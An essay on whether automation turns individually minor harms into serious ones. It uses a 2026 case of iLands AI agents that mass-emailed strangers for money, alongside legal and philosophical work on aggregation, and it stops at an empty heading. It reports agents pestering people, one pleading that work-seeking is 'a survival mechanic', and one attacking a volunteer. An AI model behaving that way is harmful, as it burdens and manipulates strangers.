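# How automation at scale changes the moral weight of individually minor harms

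## The question, its terms and one recent case

The ethics of small harms deals with conduct that hurts somebody only slightly, such as an unwanted email, a petty insult, or worthless code that a volunteer has to read before rejecting it. People mostly let such things go. The difficulty starts when there are many of them. Philosophers have argued over whether small harms to different people add up to a large one, and over what a person has done wrong when they contributed almost nothing to a bad outcome. Lawmakers and email providers faced a practical version of this problem with spam.

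Automation matters here because it removes the effort that used to limit the number of minor harms. Software built on AI models can now repeatedly find strangers, read what they have published, and write and send each of them a specific message, without a person operating it. Does that make a small harm serious? If so, is that because of the total harm, the effect on whoever receives the most of it, or something about the decision to run such software? A case from August and September 2026 is a good place to start because nobody in it seems to have set out to do anything terrible.

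### The iLands emails

iLands is an app that the startup PawLogic released in late July 2026. A user creates an AI character with a name, a profile and a memory that carries over from day to day, and the character then acts by itself. It posts, makes things and trades with other characters. Each one runs on a balance of platform tokens, an internal currency that stands for the cost of computing (and is distinct from the fragments of text that people in AI usually mean by "tokens"). According to PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026), the company's press release, reasoning, communicating and using tools all consume tokens, and an agent that runs out goes dormant, keeping its history and its possessions.

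Dan Hon, a newsletter writer who later received one of the emails, explains in *Dan, stop encouraging it* (Things That Caught My Attention, 2026) how the agents work. A controlling program gives an AI model starting instructions. The model produces text, some of which consists of commands to a computer. The program carries out the commands, feeds the results back to the model, and repeats the process until a stopping condition is met. Hon says that on iLands the instructions include earning money, and that the money earned helps determine how long the loop keeps running. An agent without customers therefore has a continuing reason to look for some.

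There were apparently few buyers inside the app. *An "AI Agent" is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) offers a likely explanation: people who can generate their own agent have little reason to pay for another agent's work. So the agents wrote to strangers. Their offers included fact-checking an article for $20, explaining what an AI agent is for a fee, and describing what is visible on street-view maps (Koebler, 2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*).

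Jeff Sebo, an ethicist at New York University who studies whether AI systems might be conscious, began noticing the emails on September 9. He told Koebler that he had received roughly 40 in a week, some within half an hour of each other. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and in most the sender asked for a donation or paid work. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the journalist Ernie Smith reported receiving over a dozen in three days, including offers to do his research for around $25. Smith, a freelancer, found the emails a nuisance and was also insulted that the senders were after his own line of work.

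Other recipients reported fewer emails. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, counted a little over a dozen at the news site Futurism in six weeks, which is two or three a week against Sebo's five or six a day. Smith's figures vary by source. His article also mentions half a dozen emails in two days, and on the social network Mastodon Smith (2026) complained of four in three hours. favour_ilands, an account that by its own disclosure belongs to an AI agent on iLands, collected these discrepancies in October in *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*. The figures cover different periods, so they can all be true, but nobody can derive a sending rate from them.

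Kaixin Tang, PawLogic's founder, apologised to Sebo on X. He wrote that the company's review had found no instruction from the platform and no human coordination behind the emails, "but the burden on recipients is just as real". He added an unsubscribe option, which Koebler confirmed was working, and said the company was considering limits on sending rates and ways to stop several agents from writing to the same person.

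Tang had also reported that the platform had more than 27,000 agents, each spending an average of about 230 tokens a day, at roughly 1,000 tokens to the dollar. New agents started with between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens, enough for about two to six weeks at that rate. Agents created at the launch would therefore have run short between early August and early September, about when recipients began to complain. This may be a coincidence, because agents can also earn from one another, PawLogic was covering much of the cost itself, and only 173 agents had gone dormant when Tang wrote.

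The total number of emails is not public. Kgomo, in *When the Senders Are Machines*, who received one on September 8, points out that any claim about scale would need delivery records and a defined period of observation. Still, a rough estimate gives some idea of the sizes involved, as long as one remembers that its main input is an assumption. Suppose each agent sent one email a day, and each email cost its reader 20 seconds. Then:

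- readers would lose 27,000 × 20 seconds, or 150 hours, every day;
- the whole population of agents would cost 27,000 × 230 tokens, or about $6,200, a day to run, which is 23 cents for each agent.

Agents may well send fewer than one email a day. Codega followed the public log of a single agent, Valdris, and the entries reported for September 11 to 16 include one pitch that it actually sent. At one email a week per agent, the loss falls to about 21 hours a day. But each email may take more than twenty seconds to deal with. Kgomo observes that an irrelevant pitch is easy to reject, while a plausible criticism of one's own project takes thought. The number of agents has also grown since the original estimate. iLands counted 77,508 active agents on October 23, which would mean a loss of about 430 hours a day if each sent one twenty-second email daily.

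A hundred and fifty hours is nearly four working weeks. On the same assumption, that time is spread across up to 27,000 people who each lost 20 seconds, and most of them would have forgotten about it within a few hours.

### What counts as minor, and who is responsible

A *minor harm* is one that, taken alone, would justify at most a complaint, such as a few seconds lost, a few cents taken or a moment's irritation. Most of the iLands emails fit this definition. JayJay, the founder of a database program called DB Pro, received one after mentioning his product in a public discussion, along with a similar email from another company's agent. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, he calls the two emails relevant, brief and open about being automated, and does not think them scandalous. His complaint, which the case justified, is that the message takes the sender little effort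 to produce but still takes him time to read, and that an agent can immediately do the same thing again.

Some of the emails had faults unrelated to how many were sent. Tangermann describes an agent called Yun whose profile picture looked like a child, and which pleaded that its token budget made looking for work "a survival mechanic". Playing on pity like this would be objectionable even in a single email. The DB Pro emails are a clearer test of whether scale matters, because almost everything wrong with them, if anything is, comes from how many more like them there could be.

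An *AI agent* is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending email or posting, without a person approving each one. Such agents also exist outside iLands. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) describes one running on somebody's laptop that had also started emailing journalists. The *operator* is the person or company that sets an agent running and gives it its task. This is usually one party, but on iLands the role is split. A user named "Maltrix" created Valdris and, Codega supposes, told it to make something and sell it, while PawLogic designed the platform so that every agent on it needs to earn tokens. Both can still be operators even though Tang found that nobody had directed the emails, because an operator need not have chosen, or even known about, any particular message.

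The *moral weight* of a harm covers three separate questions: how wrong the conduct is, how much we may ask other people to bear to prevent it, and what we may do to the person responsible.

How wrongly someone acted can be a very poor guide to how much should be done to prevent a repeat. If a software fault sends a million people a blank message, perhaps nobody did anything very wrong, yet it would be worth a good deal of trouble to prevent the next one. A person who writes one vicious note to a stranger plainly does wrong, but that is no reason to restrict everybody else's email.

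In the iLands case, Maltrix's part looks close to blameless if judged by the single pitch that Valdris sent. The burden that prevention may place on people depends on the measure. An unsubscribe link is almost no burden to anyone. A ban on agents writing to strangers would be a greater one, because some recipients welcome the contact. iLands reports that the philosopher Henry Shevlin replied to one agent's email and that this led to a paid commission. Whether anyone should lose an account or pay a fine depends on what the operators knew and could have foreseen, which can't be determined from the number of hours lost.

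### Three patterns

Sebo's inbox is a case of *many harms to one person*. At 20 seconds each, 40 emails take about 13 minutes, a small part of a week. But time may be the wrong measure, because the emails were also 40 separate interruptions. Most were requests for money, and in some the sender claimed to need it to persist, which is probably harder to dismiss for someone who researches whether such systems have interests. Whatever the right measure is, all of the harm fell on one person, who can say how bad it was.

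JayJay and Kgomo each received one iLands email. Their cases fit a different pattern, *one harm to each of many people*. The estimate of 150 hours a day is a total of such harms, and no individual loses anything close to that much time. The problem of aggregation is whether the total of harms added up across different people has any moral importance of its own.

Harm can also come from *many senders who each do little*. Valdris is a good example of such a sender because its log suggests it was fairly considerate. It wrote to the games site Rascal on September 11. The next day it checked the rules of another site, EN World, found that they excluded AI-generated work, and did not write. When someone at Rascal replied with the site's policy against AI, Valdris recorded the answer as a no. Nobody has published a breakdown of who sent the 40 emails Sebo received, but suppose they came from 40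 agents with 40 different users. Each user could truthfully say that without their agent Sebo would still have received 39. This is a version of the no-difference argument, which holds that an act cannot be wrong because of its effects if it does not make the outcome worse.

This can happen without any coordination. An agent looking for someone who might care about AI agents will search the web and find the few people who write about AI consciousness. Forty agents that each make this sensible choice will end up emailing the same person.

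Changing the details of the case separates the patterns. If one user's agent had sent Sebo all 40 emails, he would have a complaint and one operator to address it to. If 40 users had each sent one email to a different stranger, nobody would have sent or received more than one, and only the total would be left to object to. If 40 users each write once to Sebo, he may have a substantial complaint, but no single operator has done much to deserve it.

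This is why no single argument works for all of them. When the harms fall on one person, hardly anyone doubts that they may be added together, but it is unclear how they combine, and whether the fortieth email does more harm than the first or less. When they fall on many people, the size of each loss may be clear, but people disagree about whether a sum that nobody experiences gives anyone a reason to act. When there are many senders, people can fully agree about how bad the result is and still not know what any one sender did wrong. Proof that Sebo had a miserable week, for example, would not show whether Maltrix did anything wrong.

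The same distinction applies to the measures Tang mentioned. A link that unsubscribes a person from all iLands emails would have spared Sebo most of his 40, but it does nothing for people who only ever get one, since they have read it by the time they reach the link. A limit on how often each agent may write would not have helped Sebo if 40 agents each wrote to him once. Stopping agents from writing to someone whom another agent has already contacted would have helped him, but the other 39 emails might have gone to 39 other people instead.

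## Why small harms are usually let pass, and what automation changes

Most people who get a worthless email delete it and do nothing more. There are at least four good arguments for doing so, all of which date from a time when the sender was a person with limited time.

### Not worth the trouble

One argument for letting small harms pass is the *de minimis* principle, which holds that law, and by extension morality, does not concern itself with trifles. Responding to any harm takes time and money, and when the harm is trifling, this burden is greater than the harm itself, so it is sensible to let the harm pass. A legal blog post, *De Minimis Non Curat Lex* (2013), describes a California case in which a court applied the principle because bringing an appellant back for resentencing would have cost the public far more than the sum in dispute.

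The de minimis maxim is advice about where to spend effort, and it leaves open whether somebody did wrong. *Why De Minimis Should Not Be a Defence* argues that in criminal law the maxim may help courts to interpret an offence but should not excuse someone who has committed one. Courts don't follow the maxim very faithfully. Miller (2024), in *De Minimis Non Curat Lex?*, calls it "not true at all", because so much of the law is about little things. What counts as little also depends on who is judging. Bentham, in *Of the Influence of Time and Place in Matters of Legislation*, complained that equity courts turned away claims of up to ten pounds as trifles, when ten pounds could keep a family for half a year.

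The case for letting small harms pass assumes that each response deals with only one harm, and this assumption fails when an AI agent does the sending. Suppose that getting a sender to stop takes an hour's work, and that each email takes its reader 20 seconds. An hour's work to prevent one email would be absurd. But preventing 180 emails would save readers as much time as the work takes, and preventing 10,000 would save them about 56 hours. Few people ever send strangers 180 unwanted messages, so it was usually safe to ignore the number of harms a response would prevent.

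This calculation adds up different people's losses, a step some philosophers reject. It also gives no individual reader a reason to act, since whoever spends the hour saves only 20 seconds of their own. Daniel Solove, a legal scholar, makes a similar complaint about privacy rights, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *The Doomed Quest for Individual Privacy* (2023). To use these rights, people would have to send separate requests to hundreds of companies and keep repeating them, because the companies never stop collecting data. Each reader may therefore be right to let the email pass, and the sender keeps emailing.

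The law can have the same blind spot. According to *Privacy Nicks* (2024), lawmakers and judges usually consider only whether a privacy harm reaches a threshold. If they assess each incident separately, a sender can stay below the threshold however many messages they send.

### Give and take

Neighbours put up with each other's noise partly because they make noise themselves. The argument for this tolerance relies on reciprocity, the condition in which people impose roughly equal small harms and risks on one another. It also assumes that everyone would lose more from a rule against such harms than they would gain.

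The classic legal statement comes from *Bamford v Turnley*, an English case of 1862 about a man who burned bricks on his own land and sent the fumes over his neighbours. One of the judges, Baron Bramwell, described a rule of "give and take, live and let live" for the ordinary use of land. He reasoned that ordinary nuisances are fairly trifling, and that the person who complains of one will create the same nuisance himself. The rule did not cover the brick kiln, and its owner lost. Another judge, Chief Baron Pollock, thought no single definition of nuisance would work because so much depends on the circumstances, including whether the nuisance is "occasional or continual".

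Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, turned this idea into a general account of who should pay for accidents. People must bear, without compensation, the risks that they all impose on each other, but they have a claim when somebody injures them through a risk "greater in degree and different in order" than the risks they create. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other equally, so neither owner owes the other anything for a collision unless somebody was negligent. If a plane falls on a house, its owner owes compensation even without negligence, because houses pose no danger to planes. Most households have pets, children or friends who create some risk for the neighbours, and these risks roughly cancel out, but the risk from an unruly horse in the city does not.

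Fletcher was writing about injuries, but his reasoning applies easily to annoyances. Jeff Sebo presumably sent no unwanted email to the users whose iLands agents wrote to him. He also could not really have annoyed them in return, because a reply would have used some of an agent's tokens without interrupting anyone.

Slavny (2024) argues in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate* that what matters is how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity, and that these considerations override the imbalance itself. For unwanted email, this changes the reason for the verdict more than the verdict itself. An operator can prevent the messages more easily than thousands of readers can, and gets most of the benefit.

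A harder problem for reciprocity is that automation could eventually restore it. If everyone ran an agent that wrote to strangers, everyone would impose about as much as they suffered. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) notes that in English law even a substantial interference with a neighbour creates no liability if it comes from an ordinary use of land. By that reasoning, mass email might become excusable once it was normal. Fletcher's own principle gives a better answer, since it entitles people to the *maximum* security compatible with the same security for everyone else. People who all overwhelm each other with email have equal security, but less than they could all have.

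Even when a risk is not reciprocal, Fletcher's theory gives the victim a claim to compensation, but not a right to have the activity banned or the person responsible punished.

### Effort as an unwritten limit

A person who pesters strangers has to spend time on each one. They get tired or bored, and somebody may eventually recognise them. These limits keep the number of minor harms low without a rule, so one seems unnecessary. This argument depends entirely on facts about human beings, so automation can undermine it more easily than the other three.

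Surden (2007) argues in *Structural Rights in Privacy* that law is only one way of restraining people. People build fences to make entry difficult, for example, but Surden is more interested in obstacles that nobody designed, which he calls latent structural constraints. American court files contain social security numbers and financial details, and for a long time anyone could look at them. Doing so meant visiting the records office, asking a clerk for boxes of paper, and reading thousands of pages. Few people bothered, so the information was reasonably safe. When courts put searchable files on public websites, that protection disappeared, although nobody had decided to remove it.

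Surden calls this a "rights-shift" and compares it to the repeal of a law. On this view, the absence of a rule against some conduct is poor evidence that society was willing to allow it, because a rule may not have been needed. A new rule that replaces a lost constraint then continues an old protection, which is politically easier to defend than a new right.

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, put figures on one such loss. Their starting point was *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Alito observed that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". (He joked that in the eighteenth century the job would have taken a very tiny constable, hiding in a coach, with incredible fortitude and patience.)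 Bankston and Soltani estimated what it costs federal agents to follow somebody covertly, leaving out the price of equipment:

| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275 | $275 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $113 | $105 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 |
| Location data from the phone company | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

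Two agents have to stay within a few miles of a beeper for as long as it is in use, whereas a GPS device takes four hours of labour to fit and remove, plus a monthly fee, whether it runs for a day or for four weeks. Because nobody has to be present, extra hours of GPS tracking are almost free, and 28 days cost $240, compared with $184,800 for tracking with five cars. Bankston and Soltani propose, as a rule of thumb, that a new method violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it cuts the cost at least tenfold. They admit that this number is somewhat arbitrary.

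How would unsolicited email do on this test? Suppose a person needs 15 minutes to find a stranger, read something of theirs and write to them about it, and values their time at $20 an hour. The email costs $5. An iLands agent used about 23 cents' worth of tokens in a day, so even if it sent just one email that day and did nothing else, the cost fell by a factor of about twenty. (PawLogic was covering part of the real cost, so the true factor may be smaller.)

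I would not rely too heavily on the comparison, though, because the tenfold rule is about police power over suspects. Also, a fall in cost shows only that a barrier is gone, which is sometimes good. For example, printing made pamphlets far more than ten times cheaper, and hardly anyone thinks that readers lost a right as a result.

Automation also weakens the fear of being recognized. Loukides (2017), in *Ethics at scale*, compares a small-town pharmacist who guesses that a girl is pregnant and calls her parents with the retailer Target, whose software sent a pregnant teenager coupons for baby products, which her parents saw. The pharmacist made the decision and can answer for it, but at Target it is hard to say whether the programmer, the data scientist or the management made it. Similarly, someone who reads an email from an AI agent may know that it is automated but not whose agent sent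 it.

Agents that can act on the world have become common quite recently. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 software tools published for agents and estimated their use from downloads. Tools for taking actions, such as editing files or sending email, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Most of the use was for software work, so the figures are weak evidence of how often agents bother strangers. Stein warns that agents could flood websites and emergency phone lines meant for people, but describes such structural risks as mostly theoretical so far.

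### The price of hearing from strangers

The fourth argument is that unwanted messages come with wanted ones. Some letters from strangers lead to a job, a correction or a friendship, and neither the sender nor the recipient can reliably tell in advance which ones will. A rule strict enough to stop the worthless letters would stop some of these too, so people should put up with the rest. Agents can apparently send valuable messages too, since Henry Shevlin replied to one and a commission followed.

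But this argument holds only if valuable messages are reasonably frequent. Suppose an email takes 20 seconds to read, and a good one is worth 30 minutes of the reader's time. Reading everything is worthwhile as long as at least one email in 90 is good. Someone who gets one good email in 20 is well above that threshold. If the number of worthless emails then grows tenfold while the number of good ones stays the same, only one in 191 is good, and the sensible policy is to stop reading mail from strangers, which also hurts strangers who have something useful to say.

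The effort of writing used to keep up the proportion of worthwhile messages. If a message takes 15 minutes to write, people mostly write when they think it is worth 15 minutes. Readers therefore took a specific remark about their work as a sign that somebody had read it. Bulk email was already almost free to send, but it was usually the same for everyone, so readers could discard it at a glance. An agent can tailor every message to its reader with little extra effort. A specific remark is then much weaker evidence that the sender cares, and readers take longer to reject the message.

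### Fifty letters

To test how much effort matters here, suppose a retired engineer writes 50 sincere letters by hand, asking people she admires a question about their work. Someone else has an AI agent send the same 50 letters to the same people. In both cases, the readers lose the same amount of time and are equally annoyed. Has the second person done anything worse?

They have if the letters are made to look handwritten, but that would be just as dishonest in a single letter. So we'll assume the agent's letters are clearly labeled as automated.

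The engineer's effort does not make her letters less of an imposition. At 20 minutes a letter she has spent about 17 hours, far more than she asks of her readers, but those hours are of no use to them. If she wrote half as fast, the letters would impose on them just as much. And if arthritis kept her from writing, and she had an agent draft the letters and read each one herself before it went out, it would be strange to say that she had now wronged somebody.

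I think the remaining difference between the two senders is mostly in what happens after the fiftieth letter. The engineer is probably near the limit of what she is willing to do, and she had 50 chances to stop, for example if the first few replies were irritated. The agent can send 5,000 more as easily as the first 50, and whether it stops depends on how somebody set it up. If its operator has capped it at 50 and it stops when people object, it is hard to find any difference in how wrongly the two have acted.

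Other people may still ask different things of the engineer and the operator. Nobody needs the engineer to promise that she won't write 5,000 letters, because the effort of writing by hand already prevents it. Readers can fairly ask the operator to guarantee a limit, since nothing else provides one and a cap on sending is easy to set. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023), in *Search and Seizure Budgets*, propose something similar for the police, a fixed limit on the number of searches and seizures in a given period.

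### Cheap filters and multiplied benefits

Automation also helps the reader, because a model that can write an unwanted email can also recognise one. If filtering gets cheaper as fast as sending does, perhaps nobody is worse off. This seems right to me where filters work well, since an email that a provider's filter deletes at negligible cost, before anyone sees it, does its intended reader no harm.

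Filters have to improve just to keep up. If the volume of unwanted email grows twentyfold, a filter that catches 95% of it leaves the reader with as much as before. Any sincere letters it deletes by mistake are a new loss. Tailored messages make such mistakes more likely, and a filter that looks only at the text can't solve the problem of the fifty letters, because their text is identical.

Another question is who should do the filtering. The UK Supreme Court's *Fearn & others v Board of Trustees of the Tate Gallery* (2023) concerned glass-walled flats opposite a museum's viewing platform, which drew 500,000 to 600,000 visitors a year. A neighbour's being able to see in is not a legal nuisance, but the court held by three to two that near-constant watching by visitors was. The trial judge thought the residents could reasonably put up blinds. The majority replied that this made the victims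 responsible for avoiding the effects of someone else's abnormal use of land. The two dissenting judges agreed with the trial judge about blinds, as part of the compromise that neighbours owe each other. For email, I would side with the majority where filtering takes the reader's time or loses mail they wanted, and with the dissent where it hardly burdens them.

The other objection is that automation multiplies benefits as well as harms. An agent can help a person who writes English badly to approach strangers they would never have dared to contact. Surden accepts the general point that practical barriers are crude restraints, which block good conduct along with bad. He therefore advises policymakers not to rebuild the whole barrier, but to ask which barrier a technology has lowered, which unwanted behaviour it was holding back, and what else could restrain that behaviour while leaving the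 other uses alone.

This is a good reason not to ban agents from writing to strangers altogether, but a weaker reason to make the readers bear the burden. In the Tate case, the majority held that public benefit may lead a court to award money instead of ordering the activity to stop, but cannot justify leaving the victim with nothing. Bramwell had gone further in 1862, arguing that if an activity really benefits the public, the people who gain from it gain enough to compensate those who lose, and ought to do so.

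Suppose an agent wins one $25 job for every thousand emails. Reading those emails takes about five and a half hours in total, worth some $83 at $15 an hour, which is more than the operator could pay out of the $25. If the agent won one job for every hundred emails, the readers' loss would be about $8, which the operator could pay. Both figures ignore whatever the customers gain beyond the price. So the objection might succeed only for some agents, depending on their success rate, which nobody has published for iLands.

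## Many small harms to one person

People often add up harms within their own lives. Someone deciding whether to take a flat with lower rent but a commute ten minutes longer will multiply those minutes by the number of working days in a year. This reasoning is uncontroversial because the same person loses all the minutes and can judge whether the lower rent makes up for them. Minutes of commuting can simply be added, but the harms of unwanted messages may combine differently.

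### How the total grows

Suppose the first message does one unit of harm. If every later message also does one unit, the total grows in proportion to the number of messages. If the recipient gets used to them, each does a little less harm than the one before, and the total levels off. If each message does more harm because of the earlier ones, the total grows faster than the number of messages. The table compares these possibilities using invented rates. Each message does 5% less harm than the last under habituation, and 0.05 units more under build-up.

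| Messages received | Total harm with habituation | Total harm in proportion | Total harm with build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 40 | 17 | 40 | 79 |
| 500 | 20 | 500 | 6,738 |

At ten messages the totals are so close that it hardly matters which column is right, but at 500 the largest is more than 300 times the smallest. Someone pestering a person by hand will usually give up while the totals are still fairly close, whereas software can easily continue until they are far apart.

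Lost time probably grows in proportion to the number of messages, at least while each takes about as long to reject as the last. People may plausibly get used to bulk advertising, but they are less likely to get used to tailored emails, which they can't discard at a glance. Harm seems most likely to build up with insults, threats and demands for money. A second demand for a debt that somebody doesn't owe suggests that the first wasn't a mistake, and a third, sent after they have complained, suggests that complaining doesn't work.

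Surveys show that sustained abuse often causes much more than irritation. The Law Commission's *Modernising Communications Offences* (2021), a summary of proposals from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, cites research from 2011 in which 94.1% of people reported distress in reaction to cyber-harassment and 80.9% reported fear. It also cites a 2020 survey by Ditch the Label, in which 63% of those who had been bullied in the past year reported a moderate to extreme effect on their mental health. But these figures come from people who already counted as victims, and they don't relate distress to the number of messages, so they don't help us choose between the columns.

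### The self-torturer

Some harms are so small that the person suffering them wouldn't notice one more. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. The device has a dial that goes from 0 to 1000. Once a week he may turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between any setting and the next. At 1000 he would have $10 million, but he would be in so much pain that he'd give it all back to have the device switched off.

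He can find out what lies ahead, because at the start of each week he may try other settings before the dial goes back to where it was. Yet each weekly offer looks good, since he gets $10,000 and feels no worse, and if he accepts every one he ruins his life.

Quinn argued that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this only explains the mistake of someone who makes a plan and abandons it. A man who never makes a plan and drifts all the way to 1000 has surely made a mistake too. The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, whose view White discusses, find the mistake in the series as a whole. The man wants a life without too much pain, and because "too much" is vague, there is no particular week in which he has to stop. The whole series can then be irrational even if no single step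 is. White thinks this is incomplete and proposes to judge the man by the plan it would have been reasonable for him to make, whether or not he made one.

These philosophers disagree about the explanation but agree that the man should stop somewhere. That is enough to show that a series of acts can do enormous harm even when no single act in it makes a difference. To see the problem, the man has to compare each setting with 0 rather than with the one before it. Similarly, someone who wants to know how bad a stream of messages is should compare a month of them with a month without any, rather than the latest message with the one before.

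People notice an unwanted email, unlike a notch on the dial. The email is closer to a version of the puzzle in the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), where the man may just be able to feel each increase. More importantly, Quinn's man gets both the money and the pain. When one person gets the money and another the pain, there is much less reason to think that each step was sensible. White's proposal still applies rather well to the sender, though. An operator who never considered when their agent should stop writing to somebody hasn't broken any plan, but the recipient can still ask why the operator didn't set the limit that a reasonable operator would have set.

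### Flooded inboxes

People were harassing others with large numbers of minor harms long before they had AI agents. One method is *subscription bombing*, in which an attacker signs the victim up to a huge number of mailing lists. ProPublica's *Cheap Tricks* describes how a program scans the web for any form that asks for an email address and enters the victim's address in each one. Many of the websites then send an email asking the victim to confirm. These emails are meant to protect people from subscriptions they didn't ask for, and a single one does very little harm. Sites that skip this step make the attack worse because they start sending newsletters without confirmation. KrebsOnSecurity (2016), a security news site, reported that experts blamed the success of one large attack on the number of lists that didn't require confirmation.

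That attack took place in August 2016. *Subscription Bombing* (2016), by the spam-tracking organisation Spamhaus, reports that bots targeted over 100 government addresses and made more than 1,000 subscription requests a minute. One company found that two weeks of sign-ups using nine addresses had generated 81,000 confirmation emails, or 9,000 for each address. Brian Krebs, who runs KrebsOnSecurity, was also a target. Word to the Wise's *Ongoing subscription attack* (2016) quotes him as saying that he received a new message every two or three seconds and that his account was "basically useless" for most of a weekend.

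None of the columns in the table describes this well. If an email takes 20 seconds to deal with, Krebs was receiving emails seven to ten times faster than he could clear them, so the backlog could only grow. At one email a minute, he would have lost a third of his time but could still have found his other mail. At some rate between those two, the mailbox would become unusable, which is a different harm from losing 20 seconds many times over.

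In these attacks, a person chose the victim, and programs filled in the forms and sent the emails. The person needed very little effort or money. Hate groups shut down ProPublica's email for much of a day by attacking three of its staff, and ProPublica found that the kind of program they used sold for $5 on hacking forums.

The method is still in use, but often for another purpose. Payer and Wüest (2026), in *Subscription Bombing*, analysed 24 real campaigns that produced 46,970 unwanted emails, an average of nearly 2,000 each. Some attackers wanted to be a nuisance, and others to hide a password-reset email among the rest. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in such attacks in February 2026. In the cases described in its *Week 6* (2026), the criminals have often broken into a bank or shopping account and want the victim to miss the alert, so the serious harm comes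 from missing that one email.

### The campaigns against Maria Ressa

Insults are harder to count and trace than newsletters. The most detailed study of a single target is *Maria Ressa* (2021), from the International Center for Journalists (ICFJ). Ressa is a Filipino-American journalist who founded the news site Rappler, which investigated the government of Rodrigo Duterte, then president of the Philippines. Researchers collected 399,131 tweets directed at her between December 2019 and February 2021, along with about 56,400 Facebook posts and comments from 2016 to 2021. They used language-processing software to find and classify the abuse, and interviewed Ressa and her colleagues.

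On Ressa's professional Facebook page, 54% of 9,433 comments were attacks and 4% were supportive. After Rappler published a series on government-linked disinformation, she at one point recorded more than 90 hate messages an hour. She stopped posting on the page in 2019.

Many of these messages were serious harms on their own, including death threats and rape threats. But the most common abuse was milder. "Liar" alone made up more than 15% of the abusive terms in the tweets that the researchers examined in detail, and a journalist might reasonably ignore being called a liar once.

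The counts probably understate the abuse. The software detects only about half of abusive messages in English, and the study left out private messages, which Ressa says were the worst. However, Rappler was a partner in the research, and many of the tweets were not hostile. On the day in June 2020 when a court convicted Ressa of "cyberlibel", most tweets about her expressed shock or support.

The study reports that some of the main attacks involved fake and automated accounts, but it doesn't say what share of the abuse came from bots. The researchers identified 878 accounts behind about 1,200 highly explicit tweets. The most prolific had sent 13, and most had sent fewer than five. These accounts were newer than other accounts tweeting about Ressa, which suggests that some may have been created to abuse her. But they posted less, at 3.8 tweets a day against 12.8, which is not what one would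 expect from bots that post around the clock.

There is also good evidence that real people took part. Pro-Duterte bloggers urged their followers to flood Ressa's page to prove that they weren't bots, and in February 2019 some of Duterte's supporters turned up at Rappler's office carrying signs with their slogans. People can also run fake accounts by hand. The Conversation's *Fighting back against prolific online harassment in the Philippines* describes Rappler's discovery of 26 fake Facebook accounts that influenced nearly three million others and were run by just three people. The fake accounts planted messages in groups, and angry members then joined in. A handful of people could therefore produce a very large campaign, but they still needed a crowd to carry out most of it.

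AI agents could make the crowd unnecessary, but there is little evidence so far that anyone has used them this way. On November 14, 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) asked on Mastodon whether anybody was collecting examples of agents used for harassment. He expected both deliberate and unintentional cases to become more common, and linked to a case in which an agent had published an attack on a software volunteer.

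### A friendly remark among a hundred others

*Harrassment, Racism, & "Harmless Torturers"* (Sanchez, 2014) gives a reason to think that somebody who called Ressa a liar once can't fully defend it by saying that public figures have to expect this. The blog post applies Derek Parfit's thought experiment about torturers who each add an imperceptible amount to their victims' pain to ordinary behaviour.

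Sanchez's main example is a viral video of a woman walking around New York while men comment on her. Some viewers complained that the film lumped lewd remarks together with friendly ones, such as "How are you, miss?" Sanchez writes that a stranger compliments his appearance perhaps once a month, and that it brightens his day because he doesn't hear such things constantly. The same words can be unwelcome to someone who has already heard a hundred remarks, some of them menacing. An action can therefore be wrong because of what other people are doing.

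Sanchez holds that people deserve blame only if they know, or reasonably ought to know, that they are causing harm, individually or as part of a pattern. The argument therefore doesn't make every friendly man a harasser. A man who had no idea he was causing harm has little to apologise for, but he deserves blame if he carries on after someone explains it to him. The argument is more about what people should change than about how badly they have behaved.

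One reader commented on the post that the argument would make it wrong for a man ever to greet an attractive woman in public. Sanchez more or less accepted this, calling it "an excellent rule of thumb" that allows for context. Another reader answered that such a rule has drawbacks too, and that men would do better to learn to read the situation. A third replied that people who think they can do so are probably overconfident.

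The first reader also pointed out that if considerate men hold back, women will hear only from the others. That is probably true, and the average remark would get worse. But there would be fewer remarks, and for someone who hears a hundred a day, the number may matter more than the average. Similarly, if only considerate operators stop their agents from emailing strangers, people will receive fewer of these emails, though the average one will be ruder.

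Another objection came from a reader who said that small pains do not simply add up. He had stubbed his toe hundreds of times, and asked sarcastically whether this amounted to being shot. He thought Sanchez assumed that each pain always adds the same amount of harm. Nobody answered him, but a good answer is that Sanchez's argument requires the effect of a remark to change with the remarks around it, as in the build-up column of the table. If each remark always had the same effect, a hundred pleasant remarks would make for a very pleasant day.

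Someone who stubs a toe now and then over a lifetime heals each time, and no injury makes the next one worse. But someone who stubbed the same toe a hundred times in an afternoon would have a real injury. So the objection works against anyone who only adds up small harms to reach a large total. To answer it, they would have to show that the harms make each other worse, or come too quickly for the person to recover.

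Even when the total harm is large, it may be unclear who should address it. Another reader, Nicholas Weininger, imagined a Jewish tourist who visits a Tibetan Buddhist monastery and is distressed by the swastikas there. The distress is real, but the tourist should probably leave, and the monks needn't take down an old religious symbol. This seems right for the monastery, which is easy to avoid. But a woman can't easily avoid the street, and a journalist or an academic can't easily do without a public email address.

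### Two occasions

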